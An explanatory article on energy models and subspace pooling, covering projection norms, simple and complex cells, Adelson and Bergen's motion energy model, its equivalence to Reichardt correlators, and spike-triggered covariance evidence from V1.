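# Energy models and subspace pooling: invariant features from the length of a projection

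## Filters, subspaces and the length of a projection

An energy model turns an input, usually a small piece of an image, into one number that stays the same while some property of the input changes. It measures how strongly the input matches each of a small group of fixed patterns, squares the matches and adds them up. Subspace pooling is the broader name for this operation and its relatives, in which the group may be any size and a learning algorithm may have chosen the patterns. Vision scientists use energy models to describe how an observer could detect motion, and to describe certain neurons in the visual cortex of mammals. Machine-learning researchers later built systems that learn the groups from data. In 2026 the idea returned in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, as subspace latents. These are units that each have several directions and switch on or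 off according to the length of a projection.

The square root of the summed squares of the filter outputs is the length of the input's projection onto a low-dimensional subspace of the input space. Most of the scheme's strengths and weaknesses follow from this geometric fact.

### One filter and its limits

An image patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 numbers, which is a vector, or a point in a space with 256 dimensions. A filter w is a vector of 256 fixed weights. Its response to an input x is the dot product w · x, found by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the products. The length, or norm, of a vector x is the square root of its dot product with itself, written |x|.

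A row of four pixels can be written as four numbers that give each pixel's brightness relative to a middle grey, with negative values for darker pixels. The filter w₁ = (½, ½, −½, −½) compares the left half of the row with the right half. An edge with its bright side on the left, x = (2, 2, −2, −2), gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. A uniformly bright row, (3, 3, 3, 3), gives 0. So w₁ is selective, meaning that it responds to some inputs and stays at zero for others.

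Reversing the contrast of the edge changes the input to −x = (−2, −2, 2, 2) and the response to −4. The sign flips whatever the weights are, because the dot product is linear, so w · (−x) = −(w · x). A filter that gave the same response r to an edge and to its reversal would need r = −r, which is possible only if r = 0, meaning the filter does not respond to the edge at all.

The same problem arises with changes of position. If the edge shifts along the row one pixel at a time, and whatever leaves on the left re-enters on the right, w₁ gives 4, 0, −4, 0. The four shifted edges add up to zero at every pixel, so the four responses of any linear filter must also add up to zero. If the filter is invariant to these shifts, the four responses are equal, so they are all zero. For arbitrary inputs, the same argument shows that a shift-invariant linear filter can measure only the average brightness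 of the row.

Squaring the response removes the effect of contrast reversal, because 4 and −4 both square to 16. But over the four positions the squared response is still 16, 0, 16, 0, so the filter misses the edge at every second position.

### Two filters and a length

A second filter, w₂ = (½, −½, −½, ½), can cover the gaps left by w₁. It is w₁ shifted by one pixel. Both filters have length 1, and their dot product is ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 0, so they are at right angles. A set of vectors with both properties is orthonormal. All the weighted sums a·w₁ + b·w₂ form a subspace, here a plane in the four-dimensional space of rows, and w₁ and w₂ are an orthonormal basis of it.

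The projection of an input onto the plane is the point of the plane that lies nearest to the input. With an orthonormal basis it is easy to find, since the responses are themselves the coordinates: the projection is (w₁ · x)w₁ + (w₂ · x)w₂. By Pythagoras its squared length is the sum of the squared responses, and this quantity is the energy. For any number of orthonormal filters,

E(x) = Σᵢ (wᵢ · x)²

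and the projection norm is √E(x). Authors differ over whether they take the square root. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, define the value of an invariant feature as the sum of squares and remark that a root might be taken. The choice changes the scale of the output but never the order in which it ranks two inputs.

| Input | Response of w₁ | Response of w₂ | Projection norm |
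|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, −2, −2), the edge | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, −2, −2, 2), shifted by one pixel | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (−2, −2, 2, 2), shifted by two | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| (−2, 2, 2, −2), shifted by three | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3), uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2), fine stripes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The norm is 4 wherever the edge sits, and 0 for the uniform row and the fine stripes. An output f is *invariant* to a transformation T if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(Tx) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if the output changes in a known, corresponding way, so that f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is a fixed operation on outputs. It is *selective* to the extent that it separates the inputs of interest from the rest. In the table, the norm is invariant to shifts, and the pair of responses is equivariant because each one-pixel shift rotates it by a quarter of a circle, from (4, 0) to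 (0, 4), then (−4, 0), then (0, −4). Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a unit that always outputs 7 is invariant to everything. The projection norm is interesting because it is both invariant and selective.

The length of the projection stays constant under these shifts because two conditions hold. Shifting a row with wrap-around preserves its length, and it carries every vector of the plane to another vector of the same plane. Projecting and then shifting therefore gives the same result as shifting and then projecting, so the length of the projection cannot change. Where the conditions fail, invariance is at best approximate. In a photograph, patterns that move out of a patch do not re-enter on the other side, so the length of the projection falls as they leave.

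### The length belongs to the subspace

Suppose the responses to some input are (3, 4). The norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The input inside the plane that produces these responses is 3w₁ + 4w₂ = (3.5, −0.5, −3.5, 0.5). Now keep the plane but turn the basis in it by 45 degrees. The new filters are

u₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0)

u₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2 ≈ (0, −0.71, 0, 0.71)

and their responses to the same input are 7/√2 ≈ 4.95 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The squares are 24.5 and 0.5, which again sum to 25, and the norm is still 5.

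The two bases span the same plane, but their individual filters look quite different. In the first basis, w₁ compares the left half of the row with the right half. In the second, u₁ compares the first pixel with the third and ignores the other two. The responses to the same input also look different. The pair (3, 4) suggests a blend of two features in similar amounts, while (4.95, 0.71) suggests one feature with a trace of another. No single coordinate is privileged, because its value depends partly on the choice of basis. For a given input, the norm of the responses depends only on the subspace.

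The length of the projection is the same in every orthonormal basis of the subspace. Changing the basis multiplies the list of responses s by an orthogonal matrix Q, which satisfies QᵀQ = I, so |Qs|² = sᵀQᵀQs = sᵀs = |s|². Other ways of combining the responses depend on the basis. In the example, turning the basis raises the largest response from 4 to 4.95 and lowers the sum of the absolute values from 7 to 5.66. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues for subspace latents because a penalty on the feature itself must not depend on the choice of basis, which leaves only the ordinary length. Functions of the length, such as the energy, are also independent of the basis.

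All this requires the filters to be orthonormal. The unit-length filters w₁ and u₁ span the same plane as before, but they are at 45 degrees to each other, and the squares of their responses, 3 and 4.95, sum to 33.5. This sum counts the shared part of the two filters twice, so it is not the squared length of the projection onto the plane. To get that length, one first has to convert the filters into an orthonormal basis.

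What lies outside the subspace matters too. Write the input as x = p + r, where p is the projection and r is the remainder, which stands at right angles to the subspace. Then |x|² = |p|² + 2p · r + |r|², the middle term vanishes, and

|x|² = E(x) + |r|²

where |r| is the distance from the input to the subspace. Take the row (5, 5, 1, 1), which is the edge from before on a brighter background. Its squared length is 25 + 25 + 1 + 1 = 52. The responses of w₁ and w₂ are 4 and 0, so the energy is 16. The remainder is (3, 3, 3, 3), with a squared length of 36, and 16 + 36 = 52.

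For a given input, then, a larger energy means a smaller distance to the subspace. An old method of pattern recognition relies on this. *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 1999) describes the method, which gives each class of pattern its own subspace and assigns an unknown pattern to the class whose subspace leaves the shortest remainder. Choosing the subspace with the longest projection would give the same answer.

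The equivalence does not hold between different inputs, because the projection norm depends on both how well the input fits the subspace and how strong the input is. The pure edge (2, 2, −2, −2) and the edge on a bright background both have a projection norm of 4, although the first lies entirely inside the plane and the second lies mostly outside it. Doubling the contrast of any input doubles its projection norm and quadruples its energy without improving the match. Dividing the energy by |x|² measures the match alone. The result is the squared cosine of the angle between the input and the subspace, which is 1 for the pure edge and 16/52 ≈ 0.31 for the edge on a bright background.

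### Simple cells, complex cells and Gabor filters

The contrast between a filter and a projection norm has a biological counterpart in simple and complex cells, a distinction older than the mathematics of energy models. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single neurons in forty anaesthetized cats while shining slits, edges and spots of light on a screen. They sorted the neurons by receptive field, the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence a cell's firing. They classed 233 of 303 cells as simple and the other 70 as complex.

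A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, side by side with straight boundaries. Light within one region sums, and light in opposing regions cancels. Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to a new shape from a map of these regions. The cell behaves much like a linear filter with positive weights in one region and negative weights in the other, though the likeness is not exact because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Its response depends on both the position and the orientation of the stimulus. For the common types with a narrow centre, tilting a slit more than 5 to 10 degrees from its best orientation usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

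Like simple cells, complex cells respond only to stimuli of a particular orientation, but they are less sensitive to position. One complex cell fired to a correctly oriented slit anywhere in a field of about 2 by 3 degrees. Hubel and Wiesel could not map such a field with small spots, which either had no effect or evoked mixed responses throughout. In another complex cell, a narrow slit in one half of the field worked well, but a large rectangle that filled the same half was quite ineffective. The division between simple and complex cells was less clear than the counts suggest, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that further study might have shown some of these to have complex properties.

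Hubel and Wiesel proposed a tentative hierarchy to explain the complex cells. A complex cell would receive input from a set of simple cells that share one orientation and have their fields staggered across a wider area, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites some of them. They found this odd because each earlier step in the visual pathway had made cells more selective, while the supposed higher-order cells were in one sense less selective than the cells that feed them.

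The scheme is a wiring diagram and doesn't specify any arithmetic. The energy model provides one way to calculate the response, which is to treat the simple cells as the filters and add their squared responses. Hyvärinen and Hoyer explicitly treat the response of a complex cell as the norm of the projection of an image patch onto a subspace. But one cell in the 1962 recordings does not fit the energy model. It responded to a vertical edge over a region about 16 degrees long, as an energy unit with enough filters might, but it fired when the light came on to the left of the edge and was inhibited when the light came on to the right. A pure energy unit would have responded the same way to both, because the energy is the same for x and −x.

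The usual mathematical stand-in for a simple cell is the Gabor filter, a wave that fades out on both sides. Across its stripes the weights follow

g(p) = exp(−p²/2σ²) · cos(2πp/λ + φ)

where p is the position, λ the width of one cycle of the wave, σ the width of the bell-shaped envelope and φ the phase, which sets where the wave stands under the envelope. A second bell curve limits the filter along the stripes, and the whole can have any orientation. With φ = 0 the filter has a bright bar in the middle; a quarter of a cycle later it has an edge there instead. There is evidence that such filters suit natural images and are more than a convenience. Hyvärinen and Hoyer cite earlier work in which a learning method that received only patches of natural scenes arrived at filters with the main traits of simple cells (confined to a small area, oriented, tuned to a band of stripe widths), and a comparison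 with recordings from macaque cortex that found a good match on most parameters.

The motion energy model uses pairs of Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle, which are the realistic version of w₁ and w₂. In the four-pixel row, w₁ and u₁ are samples of the same wave, which has a period of four pixels, taken half a pixel apart, so rotating within the plane slides the wave along the row. Each projection onto the plane has a length and an angle. The length shows whether a wave of this period is present and how strong it is. The angle, or phase, gives the wave's position, so a unit that outputs only the length discards the position. In a subspace with more dimensions, the length is still a single number, but more coordinates are lost. Fel and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks when they ask which factors are present in an activation and, separately, where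 the activation lies within each factor.

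## How a quadrature pair measures motion energy

Two filters a quarter of a cycle apart can measure movement as well as still patterns if their weights extend over time. *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) uses this idea to model human motion perception. The model treats the whole sequence of frames as one pattern and filters it, without matching features between frames. Many earlier models found a feature in one frame, found the same feature in the next, and divided the distance by the time. This works for a single moving bar, but people also see motion in a rapid sequence of random stripe patterns, at different speeds in different places, and there it is unclear what counts as a feature or which features match.

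### Motion as a slant

The stacked frames of a film form a block with two dimensions of space and one of time. A vertical bar that moves sideways becomes a slanted slab in this block. The bar looks the same along its length, so one slice through the block is enough to show its motion, with position x running across and time t running down. A stationary bar appears in the slice as a vertical stripe, which leans to one side or the other if the bar moves, and leans further the faster it moves.

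Detecting motion therefore amounts to detecting orientation, which simple cells already do in ordinary space. In a film of the moving bar, the stripe is broken, with a gap or a small step at each change of frame. A filter that blurs over the gaps responds almost as it does to continuous movement. Adelson and Bergen concluded that the motion people see in a rapid film needs no separate explanation, because the film contains much of the same slanted pattern as the real movement.

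### From separable to oriented filters

A filter for this slice has a weight for each position and each moment of the recent past. The simplest kind is *separable*, meaning its weights are a product, w(x, t) = s(x) · h(t). A separable unit weights the light across its field by s and passes the total through a temporal filter h. Its weights form a checkerboard of positive and negative patches with no slant.

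A separable filter can respond strongly to a moving edge and not to a stationary one, but it responds equally to leftward and rightward movement. A drifting grating, a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, shows why. The size of the filter's response is the gain of its spatial part s at the grating's spatial frequency (cycles per degree of visual angle) times the gain of its temporal part h at the grating's temporal frequency (cycles passing a point per second). Reversing the direction changes neither gain, so the response stays the same size.

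A direction-selective filter needs slanted weights, such as those of a Gabor filter extended over time so that its wave drifts. Adelson and Bergen thought such a unit would be hard to build directly from neurons, because each position in its field would need its own temporal response. They took their solution from Watson and Ahumada's *A look at motion in the frequency domain* (1983), which added the outputs of two suitably chosen separable filters. In a note added in proof, Adelson and Bergen also credited Fahle and Poggio with an earlier description of oriented filters as sums of separable pairs.

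The neatest version of the construction starts with two spatial weightings, s₁ and s₂, and two temporal ones, h₁ and h₂. For space, Adelson and Bergen used the second and third derivatives of a bell curve. For time they used

h(t) = (kt)ⁿ e^(−kt) [1/n! − (kt)²/(n + 2)!]

with n = 3 and n = 5, where k sets the time scale. They attached no special importance to these functions, which are plausible approximations to filters inferred from experiments on human vision. The two spatial and two temporal weightings combine into four separable filters. Write F and F′ for the responses of s₁ combined with h₁ and h₂, and G and G′ for those of s₂ combined with h₁ and h₂.

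The table shows the ideal case for a grating, where s₁ and s₂ differ by exactly a quarter of a cycle, as do h₁ and h₂, and all gains are equal. Here ω is the grating's temporal frequency, in units that make ωt an angle.

| Response | Grating moving right | Grating moving left |
|---|---|---|
| F | cos ωt | cos ωt |
| F′ | sin ωt | sin ωt |
| G | −sin ωt | sin ωt |
| G′ | cos ωt | −cos ωt |
| F + G′ | 2 cos ωt | 0 |
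| F′ − G | 2 sin ωt | 0 |
| F − G′ | 0 | 2 cos ωt |
| F′ + G | 0 | 2 sin ωt |

Each separable response is equally large for both directions, and only the signs of G and G′ differ, so each sum or difference doubles for one direction and cancels for the other. This gives two filters for rightward motion and two for leftward motion, with the members of each pair a quarter of a cycle apart. With realistic filters, the cancellation is incomplete and the quadrature is only approximate.

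### Squaring and adding

All four oriented filters are linear, so each has the weakness of w₁ in the four-pixel row. As a grating drifts steadily to the right, the output of F + G′ changes sign, passing through zero twice in every cycle. A dark bar gives an output of the opposite sign to that of a light bar moving the same way. So the output at any single moment does not show whether anything is moving.

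The second member of the pair fixes this. Let A be the amplitude of the grating as the filters register it, which is its contrast times their common gain, and let φ be its phase relative to the first filter at a given moment. The first filter responds with A cos φ. The second, 90 degrees behind, responds with A cos(φ − 90°), which equals A sin φ. The energy is

E = (A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A²(cos² φ + sin² φ) = A²

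and the phase has dropped out. With A = 10 and φ = 30°, the responses are 8.66 and 5, whose squares are 75 and 25. By the time the grating has drifted on to φ = 100°, the responses are −1.74 and 9.85, and the squares are 3 and 97. Steady movement therefore gives a steady output, which matches how such a grating looks to an observer. Reversing the contrast adds 180 degrees to φ and changes nothing either.

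When a thin bar is at position p under a bell-shaped window e(p), the two Gabor responses are e(p) times the cosine and e(p) times the sine of the same phase, so the energy is e(p)². The energy rises and falls smoothly as the bar crosses the field. It depends on where the bar is relative to the window, but not on how the bar lines up with the individual stripes of the filters.

Computing the energy requires squaring signed responses, but neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. *A Model of Neuronal Responses in Visual Area MT* (Simoncelli and Heeger, 1998) describes the usual solution, which uses four units with phases 90 degrees apart. Each unit sets negative responses to zero and squares the rest. The units at 0 and 180 degrees have opposite responses L and −L, only one of which can be positive, so together they contribute L². The other two units contribute the square of the second filter's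 response in the same way.

The ingredients of the scheme were known in physiology before 1985. *Phase Relationships between Adjacent Simple Cells in the Visual Cortex* (Pollen and Ronner, 1981) reported on pairs of neighbouring simple cells. *Temporal covariance model of human motion perception* (van Santen and Sperling, 1984) cites such pairs in cats as examples of matched cosine and sine fields. *Visual cortical neurons as localized spatial frequency filters* (Pollen and Ronner, 1983) suggested that a complex cell's mean firing rate represents the amplitude of a local frequency component and seldom conveys its phase precisely. This is the same division between length and angle, although Adelson and Bergen do not cite either Pollen and Ronner paper. Whether recorded cells carry out the two-filter computation is a separate question.

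### A pair that is slightly out of quadrature

The phase drops out only if the filters are exactly 90 degrees apart and equally strong. Suppose instead that they are δ degrees apart, so that the responses are A cos φ and A cos(φ − δ). Using cos² θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ) on each square gives

E = A²[1 + ½ cos 2φ + ½ cos(2φ − 2δ)] = A²[1 + cos δ · cos(2φ − δ)]

For δ = 90° the second term vanishes. For δ = 80°, cos δ is 0.17 and

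E = A²[1 + 0.17 cos(2φ − 80°)]

The energy now varies by about 17% above and below its mean, from 1.17A² at φ = 40° to 0.83A² at φ = 130°. It ripples twice per cycle of the grating, so a pattern drifting at 4 cycles per second makes the output fluctuate 8 times per second. Taking the square root of the energy reduces the ripple to 8 or 9%. The ripple in the energy would be 9% if the filters differed in phase by 85 degrees, and 50% if they differed by 60 degrees.

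A phase error of 10 degrees is easy to make. One crude way to get the second filter, which Adelson and Bergen mention, is to shift the first one sideways by about 90 degrees of phase. But a fixed shift is a quarter of a cycle for only one stripe width. If the stripes are an eighth wider, the same shift covers 90/1.125 = 80 degrees. A pair of even and odd Gabor functions largely avoids this problem. Unequal filter strength also makes the energy ripple. If the second filter is 10% weaker than the first, the energy varies between A² and 0.81A².

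Filters 80 degrees apart in phase do not form an orthonormal basis, so the sum of their squared responses is not the squared length of a projection. For a single grating, subtracting 0.17 times the first response from the second and dividing by 0.98 corrects this. The result is A sin φ, so the energy again stays constant as the phase changes.

Even a perfect pair gives constant energy only for one grating at a time. If two gratings with amplitudes A₁ and A₂ and phases φ₁ and φ₂ both fall within the range of the filters, their responses add before the squaring, and

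E = A₁² + A₂² + 2A₁A₂ cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

With two gratings, the energy depends on the difference between their phases, but it does not change if both phases advance by the same angle. If the gratings have equal amplitude A, the energy ranges from 0 to 4A² depending on that difference. So the output still depends on the phases in a complex image, even though it is invariant to the phase of a single grating.

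### Subtracting left from right

The rightward pair yields an energy R, and the leftward pair yields an energy L. The last stage of the model takes the difference R − L, called *opponent energy*. It is positive for rightward motion, negative for leftward motion, and zero for stationary patterns.

Adelson and Bergen added this stage for three reasons. Two gratings that drift in opposite directions at the same place look like one grating flickering on the spot. The motion aftereffect, in which a still scene seems to drift after someone has watched movement for a long time, suggests a balance between opposite directions. In masking experiments by Stromeyer and colleagues, leftward and rightward gratings could cancel each other's detectability. The subtraction reproduces the first effect directly, because equal motions in both directions make R − L zero.

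To compare the stages, Adelson and Bergen plotted each stage's output over time as a light or dark bar crossed its field in either direction. They used idealized filters, whereas a practical oriented filter could respond weakly to the wrong direction.

| Stage | Light bar moving right | Dark bar moving right | Light bar moving left | Dark bar moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable filter | strong, oscillating | strong, opposite sign | strong, oscillating | strong, opposite sign |
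| Oriented filter for rightward motion | strong, oscillating | strong, opposite sign | none | none |
| Rightward energy (square root) | smooth, positive | the same | none | none |
| Opponent energy | positive | positive | negative | negative |

The slant makes the filters selective for direction, squaring and summing the pair's outputs makes the response independent of phase and contrast sign, and the subtraction gives an output whose sign indicates direction. This opponent output is the difference between two squared projection lengths, one for the rightward plane and one for the leftward plane, so it can be negative and is not itself a squared length. It can be zero when no pattern is present, when a pattern is stationary, or when two opposite motions balance.

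Simulations of the full model reproduced several facts about human motion perception. The response to a film of a moving edge had the same sign as the response to continuous movement, but it fluctuated in step with the frames, much as an old film looks jerky. In an effect called reverse phi, observers may see a pattern of random black and white bars move left when it actually steps to the right and swaps black and white at each step. The model's opponent output for this pattern was also mostly leftward.

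A second illusion uses a square wave, a pattern of sharp-edged stripes that is a sum of sine waves. When the widest sine wave, the fundamental, is removed and the pattern jumps right by a quarter of its period, observers see it jump left. The strongest remaining sine wave has three cycles for each cycle of the original pattern, so the jump moves it right by 270 degrees of its own cycle, which is indistinguishable from 90 degrees left. A channel tuned to frequencies around that of this sine wave signalled leftward motion.

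Adelson and Bergen presented these matches as qualitative. A full prediction would have to combine channels for many spatial frequencies, and they had not worked out a rule for this. They also noted that when two moving gratings overlap, they can form a visible beat pattern that has no energy of its own, and the model cannot account for its motion. Jumps over long distances and long intervals, they added, may still require matching.

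### Why energy is not velocity

The energy of a moving grating grows with the square of its contrast, as it does for a still pattern, and also depends on spatial and temporal frequency. Suppose a unit responds best to 2 cycles per degree and 8 cycles per second. A grating with these values moves at 8/2 = 4 degrees per second. A grating with 1 cycle per degree moving at the same speed has a temporal frequency of 4 cycles per second. Both frequencies differ from the unit's preferred values, so the response is weaker. We therefore can't tell from a weak output alone whether the speed is unsuitable, the stripe width is unsuitable or the pattern is faint.

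Adelson and Bergen's remedy is to compare several channels that share a band of spatial frequencies, one tuned to leftward motion, one to static patterns and one to rightward motion. If a grating gives an energy of 8 in the rightward channel and 4 in the static channel, halving its contrast reduces the energies to 2 and 1, but their ratio is still 2. They compare this to colour vision, where the relative responses of the cones indicate colour regardless of brightness.

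The ratio stays fixed only if the outputs of all channels grow as the same power of contrast. If the static channel's output were proportional to contrast rather than to its square, it would fall from 4 to 2 when contrast halves, and the ratio would drop from 2 to 1. Adelson and Bergen expected such differences between channels to make apparent speed depend on contrast, as it does in human observers. The ratio also becomes unreliable when the static channel's output, its denominator, is small, which happens at high speeds and low contrasts. Adelson and Bergen suggested using this output as a measure of confidence, so that a velocity estimate based on a weak static response would carry little weight.

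Simoncelli and Heeger's model handles contrast earlier, dividing each simple cell's squared response by a constant plus the summed squared responses of a pool of cells. The pool covers all orientations, directions and frequencies. For strong patterns, the constant has little effect and the contrast cancels, much as it does when dividing the energy by the squared length of the input. For very faint patterns, the constant dominates and the response again grows with the square of the contrast. Because all cells in the pool share the same divisor, their relative responses don't change.

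Division alone does not make an energy unit's response a measure of speed. A unit with a preferred orientation responds only to the component of velocity at right angles to that orientation, because sliding a grating along its own stripes doesn't change the image. Simoncelli and Heeger therefore add a second stage, modelled on the middle temporal area (MT) of the primate brain, whose units combine many first-stage outputs consistent with one velocity. At a fixed contrast, a second-stage unit still gives the same response to many different velocities, so the model represents velocity by the pattern of activity across the population. The peak of that pattern marks the velocity of the stimulus.

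### The same output from a correlator

Reichardt's older motion detector, developed to explain motion vision in insects, has a quite different structure. It samples the brightness at two points, delays the signal from the left point and multiplies it by the signal from the right point. An object moving right at a suitable speed reaches the right point just as the delayed left signal arrives, so the product is large. A mirror-image subunit does the same for leftward motion, and the detector outputs the difference between the two products.

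Van Santen and Sperling adapted this correlator to human vision. The original could signal the wrong direction for a grating whose period is somewhat smaller than twice the distance between the two points, because its output contains the factor sin(2πfd), where f is the spatial frequency and d the distance. With a period of 1.5d, the angle is 240 degrees and the factor is −0.87, so a rightward grating produces a leftward signal. Van Santen and Sperling replaced the two points with extended receptive fields and showed that a quadrature pair, made of matched cosine and sine fields under a suitable window, removes this error at every spatial frequency.

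An appendix by Adelson and Bergen shows how close the two models are. Take the same four separable responses as before. A correlator multiplies them crosswise and outputs FG′ − F′G. The energy model outputs

R − L = [(F + G′)² + (F′ − G)²] − [(F − G′)² + (F′ + G)²] = 4(FG′ − F′G)

because all the squared terms cancel. Apart from the factor of 4, the outputs are identical at every moment and for every input. This holds for arbitrary spatial and temporal weightings, including the simple blurring fields of the insect models, and does not require quadrature. What quadrature adds is a steady output for a drifting grating. In the ideal case above, FG′ alone is cos² ωt for rightward motion and pulsates, while FG′ − F′G is cos² ωt + sin² ωt = 1. Van Santen and Sperling's version smooths out the pulsation by averaging over time, and so needs fewer filters.

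The correlator has the same confound. For a moving sine wave, van Santen and Sperling derive an output proportional to the square of the contrast, multiplied by one factor for temporal frequency and another for spatial frequency, with direction affecting only the sign.

Because the two models are equivalent, evidence for the elaborated correlator also bears on opponent energy. Van Santen and Sperling asked observers whether rows of flickering bars moved left or right. Under special conditions, performance depended on the product of the amplitudes of adjacent bars, as a multiplying detector predicts. Adding a stationary pattern had no effect. These results support the input-output rule that the models share, but they don't distinguish between a visual system that multiplies delayed signals and one that squares oriented ones.

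The identity holds in its simple form only when each oriented filter in the energy model is the sum of two separable filters. With three or more, the two models may still behave similarly. The identity also covers only the final output. The energy model computes separate rightward and leftward energies before subtracting them, whereas the correlator has no such stage. Its product FG′ equals ¼[(F + G′)² − (F − G′)²], which is already a difference between the two directions. If the visual system applies a threshold before the subtraction, the models make different predictions. Adelson and Bergen pointed to experiments in which observers detected very faint leftward and rightward gratings independently, which fits the energy model fairly easily and the correlator less well.

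## Whether real complex cells compute the two-filter energy

Recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1, or area 17 in cats) can test several predictions of the energy model. A complex cell should fire at a steady rate while a grating drifts across its receptive field, and it should respond equally to a pattern and its contrast-reversed copy. Two filters a quarter of a cycle apart should account for everything in the stimulus that excites the cell.

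Physiologists usually check for a steady response with the ratio F1/F0. F0 is the cell's mean response to a drifting grating, and F1 is the size of the fluctuation at the grating's temporal frequency. A steady response gives 0, while a linear filter with its negative responses cut off gives π/2 ≈ 1.57. By convention, cells above 1 count as simple. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, show a simple cell with a ratio of 1.51 and a complex cell with a ratio of 0.1.

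A low ratio is only weak evidence for the energy model, because a single squared filter also gives a low ratio. Its response to the grating is cos² φ = ½ + ½ cos 2φ, which swings between 0 and 1 at twice the grating's frequency, so F1 is 0. Squaring one filter also removes the effect of contrast sign. To tell one filter from two, or from seven, experimenters need a method that recovers the filters.

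### Pairs of bars in cat cortex

Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, looked for the filters in a cell's responses to pairs of bars. When two bars flash at different places and times, a filter's responses to them add before the squaring. As with two overlapping gratings, the energy then differs from the sum of the separate energies by an interaction term. For a quadrature pair this term is

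2e₁e₂ cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the heights of the filters' window at the two bars, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the filters there. In filters tuned to motion, points with the same phase lie along a slanted line, so a plot of the interaction should show a slanted ridge with a valley on each side.

Reichardt's correlator predicts a different plot, a checkerboard, because its interaction is zero when the bars appear at the same position or the same time and changes sign when their order reverses. Its final output does not respond to a single bar. Opponent energy has the same output, so it makes the same predictions.

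Emerson and colleagues covered each cell's receptive field with sixteen adjacent bars that switched at random between dark, grey and light every 16 milliseconds. They extracted the effects of single bars and of pairs from the responses. They analysed seven complex cells in cats, five of them direction-selective. In the cell they describe most fully, responses to single flashes did not reveal a preferred direction, but the interaction between bars formed the slanted ridge and valleys. For one pair of bars flashed in the non-preferred order, the response to the second bar was about half the expected size. The energy for one direction, before any subtraction, was the only stage in the two models that matched both the single-bar and the two-bar results.

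Three of the other four direction-selective cells gave similar plots. The fourth lacked the expected interaction when two bars coincided, perhaps because its output saturates. The comparison uses the shapes of contour plots from five cells, so it is better evidence for the kind of computation these cells perform than for how common that computation is.

The best-studied cell responded to single bars over a wider stretch than one quadrature pair could cover. Emerson and colleagues needed at least four copies of the pair, spaced half a degree apart, to reproduce this width.

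With several copies, the second filter of each pair may be unnecessary, because shifting a filter also changes its phase relative to the stimulus. Three squared filters with phases 60 degrees apart give

cos² φ + cos²(φ + 60°) + cos²(φ + 120°) = 3/2

at every φ, and larger numbers of phases spread evenly over half a cycle work equally well. The quadrature pair is just the smallest set with this property. When Emerson and colleagues replaced the four pairs with four copies of a single squared filter, the fit was about as good, and the noise in the recording prevented a decision. They suggested widening the definition of the energy model to include squared, slanted filters at various positions, without explicit quadrature.

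### How spike-triggered covariance finds the filters

Spike-triggered covariance recovers the subspace that drives a cell without fixing the number of filters in advance. Rust and colleagues showed random black and white bars on a screen, with a new set every 10 milliseconds. For each spike, they took the 16 frames that preceded it. Each frame had 16 bars, so each block of frames is a vector of 256 numbers.

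The spike-triggered average is the average of the stimulus vectors that precede a spike. If a single linear filter followed by a rectifier drives the cell, this average has the shape of that filter. For an energy unit it is flat, because x and −x are equally likely to precede a spike and cancel out.

The next step is to remove the direction of the average from every vector and compute the covariance matrix of what remains,

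C = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ sₙsₙᵀ

where N is the number of spikes and sₙ is the vector before the nth spike. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀCv measures how widely the stimuli before spikes vary along v. If this variance equals that of all the stimuli shown, the direction has no detectable influence on the cell. A larger variance means that strong values of either sign favour spikes, so the direction is excitatory. A smaller variance means that strong values prevent spikes, so it is suppressive. The eigenvectors of C are the directions in which the variance takes its extreme values, and the eigenvalues are those variances. Experimenters read the eigenvectors with unusually large or small eigenvalues as filters.

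An idealized case shows what the energy model predicts. Suppose the stimulus projections sᵢ onto a set of orthonormal filters are independent, with bell-curve distributions of variance 1, and the firing rate is proportional to Σ aᵢsᵢ². The variance along filter i before spikes is then

1 + 2aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

Two filters with equal weights give a variance of 2 along each of them and 1 in every other direction. An energy cell should therefore show a flat average and exactly two raised eigenvalues.

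The same formula shows why weak filters are hard to find. A filter with 5% of the total weight raises the variance only from 1 to 1.1. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Spike-triggered characterization of excitatory and suppressive stimulus dimensions in monkey V1*, note that the chance scatter of the eigenvalues grows as √(d/N), where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of spikes. Quadrupling the number of spikes halves the scatter, so a longer recording can reveal more filters, and any count from this method is a lower bound.

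They also warn against treating the eigenvectors as mechanisms. The analysis forces them to be orthogonal, whatever the cell's real inputs look like. Other filters could span the same subspace, so only the subspace itself is a finding about the cell.

### Two filters in cats, up to seven in monkeys

Early results agreed with the energy model. Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002), in *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, studied complex cells in cats. Rust and colleagues report that the study found two excitatory filters in most of the cells and no suppressive ones. Lau, Stanley and Dan (2002), in *Computational subunits of visual cortical neurons revealed by artificial neural networks*, trained networks to predict the responses of cat cells to random bars. The networks learned families of oriented filters with different phases, which is also compatible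 with the model.

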